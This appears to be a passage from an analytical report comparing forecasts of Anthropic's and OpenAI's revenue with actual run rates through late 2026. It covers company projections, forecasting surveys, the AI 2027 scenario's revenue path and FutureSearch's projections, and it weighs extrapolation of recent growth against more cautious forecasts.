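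Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through partners differently, which affects the date when Anthropic's revenue passes OpenAI's. According to a source in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), counting net revenue would cut Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%. That would delay the date by only six to ten days, because Anthropic was growing much faster than OpenAI.

Counting OpenAI's revenue gross makes a bigger difference. In September, OpenAI's gross run rate was 40% higher than its net run rate. If the same ratio held in the spring, its gross run rate was about $35 billion at the end of March, and Anthropic passed it between early April and May. Under every method, then, the crossing came well before August, but by September the two companies' gross run rates were almost level again.

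### The companies' own projections

In July 2025 the technology news site The Information compared the two companies' sales with projections they had made about six months earlier. Anthropic had projected 2025 revenue of $2 billion in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case, and its actual revenue was $4.585 billion. The two companies' optimistic projections for 2027 totaled $85 billion. Their combined run rate passed $100 billion in the summer of 2026, so they will beat that total unless their sales shrink.

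The table compares Anthropic's projections for 2026 with the outcomes. A footnote in PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) cites a Reuters report for the first, and Epoch AI cites reporting on what the company told investors for the second. The other two come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

| Projection | Became public | Projected | Actual |
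|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in run rate during 2026 | October 2025 | Nearly 3 times | 9 times by the end of October |
| Growth in 2026 | Early 2026 | 4 times or less | 9 times by the end of October |
| Second-quarter revenue | About June 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Run rate at the end of July | About June 2026 | Over $50 billion | $65 billion |

The second-quarter projection was only 6% too low, but much of the quarter was already over when the projection became public. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to give investors numbers it expects to beat, so the projection probably understated what its managers expected.

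Anthropic's internal plan for 2026 was roughly tenfold growth, which implied a run rate of about $90 billion by the end of the year. The run rate was $81 billion in October, so the plan may turn out to be close. The 80-fold pace that Amodei got from a single quarter would have led to about $720 billion. Extrapolating several years of tenfold annual growth gave a far better forecast than extrapolating the latest quarter.

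OpenAI's record is more mixed. The Next Web mentions reports that the company missed some internal revenue and user targets, and says its finance chief, Sarah Friar, responded by describing very strong demand. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI budgeted for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026. If that applied to the run rate, the target was about $46 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI reached $50 billion in September.

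### Surveys and panels

AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, runs a yearly forecasting survey. Around the start of 2025, it asked forecasters to predict the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave an outdated current total of $4.7 billion. The OpenAI part dated from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure given. Multiplying the correct figure by 3.4 gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the shortfall. Most of the rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents who explained their answers assumed revenue would keep doubling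 or tripling each year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8.

Epoch AI also checked whether respondents had misread "annualized revenue" as revenue for the whole year. Of the 33 explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year, so this misreading was probably not the main cause.

Most respondents followed AI Digest online, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for several tests of AI ability were nearly exact, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. They were also overconfident: of the 111 respondents who gave an 80% interval for revenue, 64 had the true figure inside it, when about 89 would have if the intervals had been well calibrated. This was the worst result among the seven questions for which Epoch AI reports intervals.

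Nine forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better on the same question. Their median was $18.2 billion when Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025) closed on 17 February 2025. They gave a 25% chance to totals above $26.2 billion, so the outcome was surprising to them but not extreme.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion that July.

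The size of that error is hard to judge because Todd gives neither the date of the forecast nor its range. If the total was about $30 billion when the superforecasters made their forecast, they were expecting it to triple in a year, which is much faster than companies of that size normally grow.

Todd's own forecast may instead be too high. His median for the revenue of frontier AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. Anthropic's run rate in October and OpenAI's net figure for September add up to $131 billion, so the total would have to grow by about 70% in the last few months of the year to reach his median. Todd concedes he may have been too optimistic, but he expects the outcome to fall within his forecast interval.

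### The revenue path in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research by 2027. It follows a fictional leading company modelled on OpenAI. The scenario's *Compute Forecast* gives the company's revenue as $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. These figures start from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and assume that annual growth slows from 300% in 2024 to 250%, 221% and 211% in the next three years.

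A critic objected online that this trend rested on two data points. The objection is statistically sound, since a line through two points always fits exactly and gives no measure of error. The person defending the trend conceded that only about two years of data existed, but pointed out that the companies had reported revenue more than once a year and had published their own projections.

AI 2027's revenue forecast was more accurate than most. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had helped to write. It had predicted a run rate of $18 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. According to Todd, the scenario gave the largest AI company a run rate of $38 billion for September 2026, while Anthropic's actual figure was around $65 billion. The forecast was closer to the $50 billion run rate of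 OpenAI, the company it was modelled on.

Revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast, while most of the scenario's other measures fell behind. OpenAI's valuation, for example, reached $500 billion months later than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that AI progress overall was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%. A forecaster can therefore be roughly right about revenue for reasons that have little to do with the rest of the forecast.

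FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that co-wrote parts of *AI 2027*, forecast OpenAI's revenue product by product. Its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* puts OpenAI's revenue run rate at about $99 billion by June 2027. AI agents, which can carry out whole tasks for a customer, account for $62.6 billion of that, up from $0.5 billion in 2025.

The firm did not consider this the most likely outcome. Its main forecast, in FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), was a run rate of $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. The forecast dates from May 2025 and starts from the March run rate of $8 billion, which was tripling every year.

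OpenAI's revenue passed $39 billion about ten months before the forecast date of mid-2027. The forecast implied that revenue would roughly double every year from $8 billion, reaching about $22 billion in August 2026. The actual figure that month was just over $40 billion, close to the $38 billion that tripling every year would have given.

### Extrapolation against caution

Forecasters who extended the recent growth rate did better over this period than those who expected it to fall. The next table shows both approaches for the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI. One column uses the previous year's growth rate, and the other uses that rate reduced by a fifth.

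| Forecast made | Target date | Same growth rate | Growth rate cut by a fifth | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Start of 2026 | $20 billion | $17 billion | $30 billion |
| Start of 2026 | August 2026 | $78 billion | $70 billion | $105 billion |

Even simple extrapolation was too low both times, because growth accelerated, but it worked over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) projected in October that OpenAI's run rate would exceed $20 billion by the end of the year, and it ended the year at about that level. In the same month, Epoch AI used the histories of other companies to argue that OpenAI would probably not reach its target of $100 billion in revenue in 2028. That forecast is still open, but the run rate now only has to double to reach $100 billion.

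These results are weak evidence for extrapolating growth at other firms. The same rule applied to Zoom in January 2021 would have forecast revenue of $11.3 billion for the following year, but actual revenue was $4.1 billion. Forecasters wrote about Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies were already growing exceptionally fast. You and Bye note that every other company devoted to developing AI models, including xAI and Mistral, still had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026.

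AI Digest named its three companies before the year began and scored every question in its survey, including those on which forecasts were too high, such as public concern about AI. This makes the survey better evidence than a list of forecasts chosen after the results were known. However, it covers only one year, and two of the three companies supplied nearly all of the revenue.

Those two companies' revenues also rose together. They sell similar products to many of the same customers, and better coding agents raised spending on both. Counting each successful forecast as a separate test would therefore greatly exaggerate the evidence. Suppose a forecaster knows of 20 fast-growing firms, three of which (15%) kept up their pace, the same share as among McKinsey's supergrowers. Counting the AI boom as one more success would raise the share to 19%, while counting it eight times, once for each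 of eight successful forecasts, would raise it to 39%.

The forecasts also differ in how much they relied on short records. Exponential growth bias may explain some of the low survey answers, but not Epoch AI's low forecast for Anthropic, which came from a fitted exponential curve. That forecast was too low because Anthropic's growth changed, which no one could have predicted from past revenue alone.

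Growth has since slowed. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August update by Lifland and colleagues, finds that revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual growth, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed 5 to 7 times for the leading company. Anthropic's run rate then grew at an annual pace of only 2.4 times from July to October, so extrapolating its earlier growth would have greatly overestimated its autumn run rate.

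### Forecasts still unresolved

The table lists forecasts whose target dates had not arrived by early December 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at the $100 billion figure for 2027 in an interview described in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (Ma, 2025). OpenAI's 2026 target comes from its projection that revenue would be 2.3 times the $13 billion it expected for 2025.

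| Forecast | Target date | Forecast value | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: Anthropic and OpenAI combined run rate | End of 2026 | $90 billion | About $131 billion |
| Todd: revenue of frontier AI companies | End of 2026 | $225 billion | About $131 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI |
| AI 2027: revenue of the leading company in 2026 | End of 2026 | $45 billion | $33.2 billion for Anthropic in nine months |
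| OpenAI: revenue in 2026 | End of 2026 | About $30 billion | Run rate of $50 billion in September |
| FutureSearch: OpenAI run rate, main forecast | Mid-2027 | $39 billion | $50 billion in September |
| FutureSearch: OpenAI run rate, *AI 2027* scenario | June 2027 | $99 billion | $50 billion in September |
| Altman: OpenAI revenue | 2027 | $100 billion | Run rate of $50 billion in September |
| OpenAI: revenue in 2028 | End of 2028 | $100 billion | Run rate of $50 billion in September |

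Anthropic needs $11.8 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter to reach the *AI 2027* figure for 2026, and sales at October's level would bring in about $20 billion. Todd's $225 billion is the year-end forecast most likely to be too high. OpenAI's figures in the table exclude partners' shares. Its gross run rate, which includes them, was $70 billion in September, so whether it reaches $100 billion in 2027 may depend on which of the two figures people use.
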